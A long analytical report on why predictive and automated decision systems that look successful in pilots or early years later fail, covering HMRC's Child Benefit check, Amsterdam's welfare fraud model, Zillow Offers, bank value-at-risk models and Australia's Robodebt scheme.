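Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, but in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because companies published little. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers answer the objections, with a higher standard for decisions that have severe consequences. As alternatives, they suggest simple priority categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

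Their opening example is a fictional state that issues driving licences based on predicted accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but drivers who pass the assessment start to see themselves as safe and take more risks, which cancels the improvement. The example shows how early success could fade, but none of the eight real cases was chosen to test how often this happens.

### Unaided decisions have many of the same flaws

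People who decide without software face most of these problems too. An employer who relies on interviews never learns how rejected applicants would have done, and applicants can rehearse their answers. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that organised groups can lobby for favourable rules. They show that predictive systems have these problems, but not that the problems do more damage there than in the process the software replaced.

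Narayanan quotes a simulation of bail decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues used to argue for prediction. In the simulation, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation couldn't show how judges would use such predictions, and Kentucky's judges largely returned to their old habits. Narayanan also cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Their answers implied that detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, more accurate predictions could still lead to wrong decisions.

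Some systems have improved real decisions. Besides the Georgia State programme and the Colorado child protection trial, Liu and colleagues cite sepsis warnings that increased treatment. They also cite a hospital where fewer patients died after another system was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

These results count against a blanket rejection of predictive systems, but they are compatible with making developers prove their case.

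### How stopping at accuracy reports success too early

A developer can calculate accuracy from old records before anyone has received help. A 2015 paper reported an AUC of 0.86 for Wisconsin's system, but the large study of the system's effect on graduation didn't appear until 2023. An official who treated accuracy as the goal could have declared success eight years before anyone had a good estimate of whether pupils benefited. The system may never have improved graduation, so the later result wouldn't mean that it had stopped working.

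Liu and colleagues propose evaluating a new model as a policy change. Evaluators would check whether predictions alter staff decisions, whether those decisions improve people's lives, and whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. The full cost includes collecting data and maintaining the software. In some cases, an agency would do better using a less precise ranking and spending that money on helping more people.

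Such evaluations need to be large when the likely benefit is small. Halving the width of Wisconsin's confidence interval for the high-risk label would take about four times as many pupils near the cutoff, or roughly 7,500. A state introducing a new system could plan a large enough trial from the start, randomly assigning schools to receive individual scores, extra resources based on school-level risk, or neither. If all the schools that received help had the same budget per pupil, the trial could test whether the help worked and whether individual scores made it work better.

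## Two pilots that led to failed deployments

A pilot is a good guide to a deployment only if the institution deploys what it tested. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, piloted a check on Child Benefit in 2024 with excellent results. It then changed the process and stopped payments to more than 14,000 claimants who were entitled to them. Amsterdam spent years building software to screen welfare applications fairly. The corrected version looked much fairer than the first when tested on old applications, but not in a live pilot in 2023, and the city abandoned the software.

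### The Child Benefit pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million British families. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it relies on parents to report that they have moved abroad. HMRC asked the Home Office to compare Child Benefit records with airline passenger data to find parents who had moved without reporting it.

Both departments knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived, according to the National Audit Office, which investigated the scheme in 2026. Airlines send the data before departure, so the records include people who cancelled their trips. The pilot also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry would seem never to have returned.

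The pilot ran from March to December 2024.

1. HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants.
2. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad in the past year.
3. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as government service overseas. Experienced staff then removed another 527, or 12% of the original matches, because payroll records showed continuing work in the UK.
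4. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who did not reply lost the benefit.

HMRC found 61% of the 3,656 ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, when the government usually expects at least £3.

The 61% counts parents who did not answer a letter as ineligible, although they may have had other reasons for not replying, so it is only an estimate of the true share. HMRC's own evaluation initially put the ineligible share higher, at nearly three-quarters, with only 933 claimants confirmed as eligible, according to *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's parliamentary answer. Auditors later counted 1,411 eligible claimants, and successful appeals may explain some of the increase.

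HMRC suspended payments to those 1,411 people although they were entitled to them. It tracked the fraud it found and the money it saved, but not how long eligible families went without the benefit. It expected these families to face only a small administrative burden.

### What changed before the rollout

HMRC made three changes before it extended the check in August 2025.

- **The payroll check moved to the end.** HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for newcomers to do first. Staff would now look at the records only after suspending payments.
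- **The data window grew from one year to five.** Nobody planned this. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants whom the Home Office matched had stayed about the same.
- **The letter grew longer.** People who had travelled to most European countries received 14 pages with more than 70 questions. The pilot's form had 14 questions. HMRC did not test the new one.

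Staff at a workshop in May 2025 decided to move the payroll check and lengthen the letter. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The cross-government board that recommended the rollout after seeing the pilot's results did not require HMRC to report such changes.

By late October, HMRC had suspended payments in 23,794 cases. Those affected included people who had cancelled a trip because of illness and parents whose child was born after the supposed absence. Residents of Northern Ireland who flew out from there and returned through Dublin also appeared to have emigrated. Some claimants told journalists that they had suddenly lost income and received demands for repayment.

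HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, when calls rose, and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone.

### How far the results fell

The pilot used a payroll check to remove people with UK jobs before opening enquiries, whereas the rollout removed them afterwards. To compare the two fairly, the National Audit Office counted every match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

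| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Found eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

In total, 59% of the people in the rollout were eligible or removed by the payroll check, compared with 46% in the pilot.

Thousands of people with UK jobs lost their payments because the payroll check came late. That alone cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include payroll cases. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone calls, which let people confirm their eligibility without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also says the simpler payroll check was less rigorous and favoured claimants. If so, some ineligible people kept their benefit, and 38% may understate how well the travel data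 identified them.

The longer data window may also have contributed, since someone who spent three months abroad four years ago may have been home ever since. Northern Ireland accounts for little of the fall. HMRC found 744 of the 826 claimants there eligible, but leaving them all out would raise the ineligible share by only about one percentage point. HMRC changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

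If staff had removed the 5,327 payroll cases first, they would have found an ineligible claimant in about 50% of the remaining enquiries. The actual share of enquiries that found one was 61% in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. By this rough calculation, about half of the fall from pilot to rollout came from checking payroll late, and the rest came from everything else.

Even if HMRC had repeated the pilot exactly, 23,794 enquiries at the pilot's error rate would have suspended payments to about 9,200 eligible claimants. Early success helped cause this part of the harm, because HMRC took the pilot's high share of ineligible claims as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments at once. HMRC postponed the payroll check because of staffing rather than early success.

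### Why MPs received different figures

The pilot also made the early signs of trouble look less serious. In November 2025, Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC expected most of the suspensions to prove correct, based on the pilot, although he acknowledged that the payroll check was missing. In December, Tomlinson (2025) said in another answer titled *Child Benefit* that the rollout's data were not comparable with the pilot's, but that the pilot remained the best assessment of the method.

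John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, gave new figures at a hearing in January 2026. HMRC had confirmed 17,048 claimants (71%) as eligible and 1,109 (just under 5%) as ineligible, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The committee's chair said this was "a lot of pain to have gone through" for so few ineligible claimants. Marks replied that the ineligible share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, because 5,600 claimants had not responded.

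In March, HMRC reported 13,700 eligible claimants and 9,600 ineligible, or 40%. Part of the difference from the January figure was a recording error in which HMRC had counted some cases it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the letter to MPs. The corrected number of eligible claimants at the end of December was about 12,800, so the January figure was more than 4,000 too high.

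Most of the rise in the ineligible share came from the order in which HMRC closed cases. HMRC could clear a parent with a British payslip in days, but the case of someone who never replied stayed open for months. By the end of December, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries that eventually confirmed eligibility, but only 10% of those that eventually found the parent ineligible.

| Position at the end of | Closed cases found ineligible |
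|---|---|
| October 2025 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 39% |

The early figures made this system look worse than it was. If a pilot closed its ineligible cases first, its early figures would be too favorable.

### The restart

HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 new ones a week and rising to 100 in late April. A separate team checked the handling of every case. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it decides. Staff check payroll records first, the travel data include ferries and trains, and HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland.

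Marks (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a letter that, by 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, almost half of which found an ineligible claimant. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes people whom payroll records clear, and the new enquiries exclude them. Without those people, the first rollout's figure would also be about 50%. The new process should spare many eligible families a suspension, but there is no sign yet that it finds ineligible claimants at a higher rate among comparable cases. The 650 closed cases may also be unrepresentative, as the first cases to close in 2025 were.

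HMRC has ended the cautious phase and made the check part of its normal work. It says the first rollout saved about £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. In September, Marks expected the five-year savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes checking older travel data, this time excluding absences from before an award began.

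### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because its project followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The city hired consultants, tested its software for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who criticised the project sharply. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the city also gave journalists unusual access. The journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on its confidential data and sent back the totals.

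The system, called Smart Check, scored new welfare applications to decide which ones an investigator should examine. Investigators could ask for bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 features, or facts about each applicant. The features did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, though a combination of other facts can act as a proxy for these.

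The city trained the model on past investigations, whose labels were partly subjective. Staff may have judged some groups "investigation-worthy" more readily than others. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

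### Fairness measures that conflict

How biased a model looks depends on the measure. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
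| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken.

As in the earlier example of a court's risk score, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 60% of the others. With *b* for a group's base rate, *s* for the share of its investigation-worthy cases that the model catches, and *d* for its false discovery rate,

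false positive rate = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

If the model caught 50% of the investigation-worthy cases in both groups, and 35% of its flags were wrong in both, the false positive rate would be 24% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while their base rates differ, unless the model wrongly flags nobody or catches no investigation-worthy cases.

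Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The city argued that the false discovery rate measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the old files were worth investigating, counting each of those Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of those non-Western cases as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. Swapping the weights for the remaining applicants brings their totals to 50 as well. The model then learns from data in which nationality and outcome are unrelated.

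After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing a trade-off between false positive shares and false discovery rates as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. Its warning is fair for adjustments that move errors from one group to another without reducing their number.

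### A cutoff set for the wrong population

From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. Investigations mostly increased, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than those chosen by staff. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff score of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but staff had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

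Suppose, for illustration, that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of new applications are investigation-worthy, and that nothing else differs. The odds are then 1 to 1 in training and 7 to 93 in use, so the model overstates the odds for every application by a factor of about 13.3. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Dividing by 13.3 gives real odds of 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94 to flag only applications with a real probability above 56%.

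The workload also changes. The first model correctly flagged about 44% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of the rest. The table applies those rates to 1,000 applications.

| Investigation-worthy | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 220 | 130 | 63% |
| 70 | 31 | 242 | 11% |

Out of 1,000 applications, staff who flagged 7% would have sent 70 to investigators, while the model would have sent 273. The true figures in Amsterdam will have differed, because the share that staff flag is not the same as the share that deserves investigation. Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but the model would then have missed more real problems.

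The other fault, which was harder to explain, was that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The reweighting may have overcorrected because the difference between groups was smaller among new applicants than in the old files. The result may also be due to chance, since three months of applications leave fewer cases in each group. Lighthouse Reports does not establish a cause.

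The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024.

### What a pilot has to hold constant

HMRC's check clearly fits the pattern of passing a pilot and then failing in rollout. Amsterdam's software is closer to an immediate failure, because it passed a test on old applications after a correction but failed as soon as it handled new ones. Its pilot served its purpose by exposing the failure. Wrongly flagged applicants still faced needless investigations, but only for three months.

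A pilot predicts a rollout only if both use the same process, including the safeguards and the kind of staff who carry them out. HMRC's pilot worked partly because its staff were experienced. Once HMRC knew it would have to rely on temporary workers, it needed a second, smaller trial with them. The National Audit Office recommends reassessing the risks, costs and benefits whenever the planned staff are not available.

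The cases in a pilot must also resemble those in deployment. HMRC's pilot used a random sample of claimants, which was sound, but the deployment searched a different span of claimants' travel history. Amsterdam set its cutoff using files that staff had already picked out as suspicious, then applied it to everyone.

The pilot and the deployment must also use the same measure. The share of ineligible claims before a payroll check is not comparable to the share after one, and an office that accepts a telephone call as proof will find fewer ineligible claims than one that requires bank statements. Both stages need the same follow-up time, or the slowest cases will distort the comparison.

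Even a pilot that closely matches the planned deployment needs a comparison group. Amsterdam's model completely replaced screening by staff, so the city could no longer measure how the two would have treated the same applications. The city could have kept a comparison by randomly assigning some applications to staff and the rest to the model.

An overall average can also hide a group for whom the system fails. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem there. That explanation is weak, because 90% of claimants in Northern Ireland were eligible in the rollout, and a rate anywhere near that would have stood out among 140 cases if someone had examined them separately. The payroll check may have hidden the pattern by removing many of those cases before HMRC opened an enquiry.

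Some conditions will always change when a system grows, so the expansion has to be a further test. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout, then more than 21,000 others within six weeks. If it had waited a month for replies to the first 2,000 and checked those people's payroll records, it could have found the fault when only about a tenth as many families were affected.

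## Builders' accounts of systems that worked and then failed

HMRC's check failed within weeks of its rollout, and auditors could compare it with a pilot from the year before. A system that runs for years inside a company rarely gets that kind of scrutiny. Often only the people who built or managed it can explain why it failed, and few of them choose to.

### A system that saved twenty times its cost

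In *The Fifth Column*, Michael Gorman (2026), a professor at the University of Dayton, describes software he built to forecast demand for a client and recommend how the client should use its capacity. The client's management audited the first year and found savings of more than 20 times the development cost. The system then ran without interruption for more than two years.

When a recession cut demand, staff began to find the recommendations wrong. The company had let Gorman go months earlier to save money, and nobody still at the company knew why the software recommended what it did. Confidence in the system collapsed, the company shut it down, and staff went back to their earlier rules of thumb.

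Gorman traces the failure to several causes, the first of which was an unstated assumption that capacity was scarce. Suppose a company can fill 100 orders a week and receives 120. Each order it accepts displaces another, so its software should charge every order for the capacity it uses, say $50. The software should then reject an order that pays $130 and costs $100 to fill, because the $30 margin doesn't cover the charge. If demand falls to 80 orders, the same order displaces nothing and would earn $30, but software that still charges $50 will reject it and leave the capacity idle. Gorman's system overvalued capacity in this way and gave no warning that the assumption had failed.

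The forecasts had also become consistently too high in the recession, because Gorman had calibrated them on several years of stable demand. Nobody was comparing them with actual demand. The client had also renegotiated contracts, so the software was maximising a profit formula that no longer applied.

Meanwhile the software had become harder to understand. In the first year it was deliberately simple, and users could trace an odd recommendation back to its cause. Over the next two years the company added finer customer and geographic categories, a more detailed model of incentives and a module for tracking strategic targets. Each addition was reasonable, but together they left users unable to judge the results. One manager at the company told Gorman that it had become a black box, which everyone trusted until they stopped trusting it entirely. Some users who can't judge a system's results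 accept all of them, which is automation bias, and others override whatever looks strange.

### How success withdrew attention

During development, staff who knew the system well caught problems quickly. Once it was running smoothly, managers moved those people to work that seemed to need them more, and monitoring became less frequent. Gorman considers each manager's decision rational but the result disastrous for the system. New leaders increase the danger because they see the cost of maintenance but not the problem the software prevents.

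This is the clearest case so far of early success helping to cause a later breakdown. The good results led to the removal of the people who would have noticed that the forecasts were wrong, though the results didn't cause the errors. Gorman lost the contract because of the recession, which soon afterwards made repairs necessary.

Gorman recommends naming an accountable owner before a system goes live and setting automatic alerts that would catch forecasts running too high for three weeks. He also suggests budgeting 15% to 20% of the development cost each year for maintenance. Based on the savings the audit found, this maintenance would have cost at most 1% of the first year's benefit.

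The account doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It also doesn't compare the failing system with the rules of thumb that replaced it, so the software might still have been better, even with bad forecasts.

### What two clean years can show

A long run without trouble is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing each month, independently of other months. Its chance of getting through 24 months is (1 − *p*)²⁴. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, set that chance to 5%:

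*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

A system with an 11.7% chance of failing each month would get through two years without a failure about one time in twenty, and would then have a 78% chance of failing within the following year. Ruling out a monthly chance above 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 months without a failure, or almost 25 years.

The 12% is an upper limit, and most systems with such a record are probably much safer. But two assumptions in the calculation may make that limit too low. The first is that every month is an independent test. Gorman's good months all came before the recession, and even 20 years of stable demand would have revealed little about how the software would behave when demand collapsed. The second is that somebody would notice a failure, which is doubtful when nobody is checking the forecasts.

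A company can get better evidence by testing the system under new conditions. Gorman suggests asking, before launch, how the recommendations would change if each major assumption were wrong by 10%, 50% and the most extreme plausible amount. A simulated fall in demand could have exposed the capacity assumption in an afternoon.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through its Zillow Offers business, which made owners cash offers, repaired the homes and resold them. To set a price, Zillow had a pricing expert adjust the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's current value. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, according to the complaint summarised in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). In February 2021,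 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without an expert adjusting it.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* says that Zillow's homes business had some success in its first few years. Zillow Group (2021) reported that the division lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, but its return on each home sold was more encouraging. Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, and in the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%. Its chief operating officer said that a good part of this came from rising house prices.

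Zillow then bought homes much faster. The figures below for purchases and sales come from The Real Deal (2021) for the second quarter and Michigan Public (2021) for the third.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Loss in the homes division |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 3,805 | 2,086 | $59 million |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | $422 million |

The third-quarter loss included a $304 million write-down, because Zillow had paid more for homes than it expected to sell them for. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group reported that the division lost $881 million before tax for the year.

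In the third quarter, Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so it was committing money far faster than it could learn from resales whether it was paying the right prices.

### Three explanations for Zillow's losses

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying the company could not predict prices accurately enough to make buying and reselling homes a safe business. On the November earnings call, Zillow Group described a swing in the return per home from a 5.76% gain to a loss of 5% to 7%. MIT Sloan Management Review also blames the model, which it says failed to adjust to a more volatile market.

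A second explanation is adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are the ones who know of the most flaws the buyer can't see. Amit Seru, a finance professor quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, points out that the owner of a flawed home is delighted by an offer based on the average home. Suppose half the homes in an area are worth $420,000 and half $380,000, and a company offers $400,000 for any of them. If 70% of the owners who accept have the cheaper kind, the average home it buys is worth $392,000. It overpays by $8,000 a home, even though its estimate of the area's average was exactly right. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) gives adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. But sellers had presumably known more than Zillow since 2018, so adverse selection alone doesn't explain such a sharp change within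 months.

Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026), a collection of rulings in the case, describes their claim that Zillow was losing to rival bidders and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up, adding as much as 7% to the prices its algorithm and analysts had set. According to the complaint, Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before these additions and 7,359 in the three quarters after them. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid for renovations, so contractors turned down work and unsold homes piled up.

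Zillow Group (2026) describes the additions as manual adjustments meant to make the algorithms more accurate. Its lawyers had earlier argued that the company was responding to existing demand from sellers. No court has decided who is right. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2026 (WLF, *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*, 2026), and the investors' lawyers say the trial is due to begin in September 2027 (Berman, Kathrein and colleagues, *Brief in Opposition*, 2026).

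The explanations can overlap. Suppose Zillow buys a home for its current value of $400,000, prices rise by 6%, and it sells the home for $424,000. It concludes that its forecasts are too low and buys a similar home, now worth $424,000, for 6% more, or about $449,000. If prices then stay flat, it loses about $25,000. The loss comes from both a forecasting error and a bidding decision, and the earlier profit encouraged both. The complaint alleges that Zillow had concluded it was underestimating price growth.

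The alleged additions are close in size to the later losses, which supports the investors' account but would also fit Zillow's version if managers raised offers because they expected prices to keep climbing. Internal records of the algorithm's price, the manual addition and the resale price for each home could help distinguish between the two accounts. If the algorithm's prices were close to the resale prices, the bidding policy caused most of the loss.

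Other evidence is less decisive. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports a Bank of America review of more than 300 of Zillow's listings, but overpayment is compatible with all three explanations. Its rivals Opendoor and Offerpad had record revenue in the same quarter, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Neither was profitable, so their survival doesn't show that they had solved the pricing problem.

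### Value-at-risk before the 2008 financial crisis

Banks had relied on clean records on a much larger scale. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, the bank estimates a 1% chance of losing more than that on the next trading day. In a year of 250 trading days, it should lose more than $50 million on two or three days. VaR doesn't measure how large those losses would be.

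That omission can hide large risks. For example, a portfolio might earn $1 million on 99.5% of days and lose $1 billion on the others. Its 99% VaR would show no loss, because losses come on fewer than 1% of days, yet it would lose about $4 million a day on average. It would also have a 29% chance of going a full year without a losing day, so a trader could well collect a bonus before anyone saw the problem.

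In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. A bank took its ten-day VaR at the 99% level and multiplied it by at least three. Supervisors also counted the days in the past 250 on which losses had exceeded the one-day VaR. Up to four such days were acceptable, five to nine could raise the multiplier, and ten or more raised it to four.

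In its annual report for 2007, the Swiss bank UBS reported 29 such days, about ten times the expected number. It wrote down $18.7 billion that year on investments linked to American home loans.

UBS explained part of the failure in an April 2008 report to its shareholders. Many of the losses came from securities with the highest credit rating. The bank estimated their risk from five years of prices for similarly rated products. Those prices had hardly moved, so even large unhedged holdings added little to VaR. For other holdings, UBS had bought protection against only the first few percent of losses and treated the remaining risk as negligible.

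The bank was already exposed when its risk figures looked good, so this was hidden harm more than decay. Calm markets could also increase the exposure. Adair Turner, who then chaired Britain's financial regulator, noted in a 2009 review that many VaR models used only about a year of prices. A calm year lowered measured risk, so banks were required to hold less capital shortly before they needed it most. VaR was never meant to measure the worst possible loss, and some of the blame belongs to the managers and regulators who treated it as a general measure of safety.

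### Degree Compass

An account of a system's success and decline can easily go beyond the evidence, as with Degree Compass, a university tool for recommending courses. Tristan Denley, a mathematician and senior administrator at Austin Peay State University in Tennessee, built it in 2011, favouring courses that a student needed for a degree and was likely to pass. Johnson (2018), in *Are You Still There?*, reports that the tool's predictions of whether a student would pass were correct almost 90% of the time, and that Denley's analysis found that the six-year graduation rate rose from 33% to 37.4%.

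A company bought the tool in January 2013, and Denley left that summer. The university kept its original version but stopped tracking how many students used it. The share of students who returned for another year rose from 67% in 2010 to 71% in 2016, then fell to 66% in 2017.

The loss of an owner closely resembles Gorman's account, and Denley thought the tool had got lost in the changes of leadership. But there is little evidence that the tool had ever raised the graduation rate or that its neglect lowered retention. Students counted in a six-year graduation rate for 2014 had enrolled in 2008, three years before the tool existed. Retention was still 71% three years after Denley left. The university was also running about 20 other programmes to help students, and the official in charge said nobody could tell which had made a difference.

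The 90% figure also means little without the base rate. If 85% of students pass a typical course, predicting a pass for everyone would be almost as accurate.

### How much weight these accounts can bear

Insiders can supply details that performance figures leave out. An outside evaluator of Gorman's system might have measured the bad forecasts but probably wouldn't have learned that managers had reassigned the people who used to check the forecasts. UBS could explain why securities worth billions barely affected its VaR.

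Such accounts are rare. Gorman argues that his field mostly publishes successes, because builders don't volunteer their failures and companies don't advertise wasted money. He has published both successes and failures himself. In *Hub Group Implements a Suite of OR Tools to Improve Its Operations*, Gorman (2010) reported a return of 22 times the investment in a system's first full year. His 2026 article names neither the client nor the industry, so readers can't tell whether the two systems are related or check the account against the client's records. He also wrote *From Magnum Opus to Mea Culpa*, another account of a failed decision-support system.

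Published accounts probably overrepresent systems that worked at first, because builders whose software never worked have no early success to be proud of and less reason to write.

Hindsight is also a problem. Gorman believes the warning signs were visible to anyone who knew where to look, but many systems gain features and lose their original staff without collapsing, and their builders have no reason to write about those changes.

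People who explain a failure may gain from the explanation. Gorman advises clients to keep the original developer on a retainer, and admits a selfish interest in that advice. Investors are suing Zillow's executives, who have a better defense if the failure came from unpredictable prices than if it came from reckless bids. The investors' case depends on the bids having been reckless.

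## Official inquiries into automated benefit, debt and grading decisions

Public inquiries and courts can compel evidence that is left out of accounts by a system's builders. They have examined software used to reclaim benefits, accuse people of fraud and grade school-leavers. In most of these cases, the harm began with the software's first decisions.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's income. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that took a person's yearly income from tax data, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If they disagreed, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

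Suppose a person earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses their job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would get only A$50. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

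If another person earned the same A$26,000 while claiming benefit and reported none of it, they really would owe the full A$6,500 they received, but averaging would again produce a debt of A$5,850. The rule uses only the yearly total, so it can't distinguish the honest person from the dishonest one. A department that measured success by the debts it raised would count both debts as successes.

The error was largest for people with uneven earnings, who are common among benefit claimants. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explains in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

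The department started a pilot in April 2015 and looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed years-old payslips to defend themselves. By Christmas 2016 the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Public criticism was already heavy, but the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

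The apparent success of Australia's Robodebt scheme was mostly forecast, not achieved. *Eureka Street* magazine reports that the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or almost A$2,000 each. *Information Age* reports that 526,000 people in total received debt notices.

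A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, the Commission heard from the mothers of young men who died by suicide after the government raised debts against them, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

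The evidence also undermined the reason for the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that the Commissioner found welfare fraud to be minuscule, despite the impression ministers had given over the years. She was struck by how rushed the scheme was and how little interest officials took in whether it was legal. She also described dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of a legal basis.

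### How Robodebt survived its warnings

People who challenged their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites many review tribunal decisions against income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise important legal points and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

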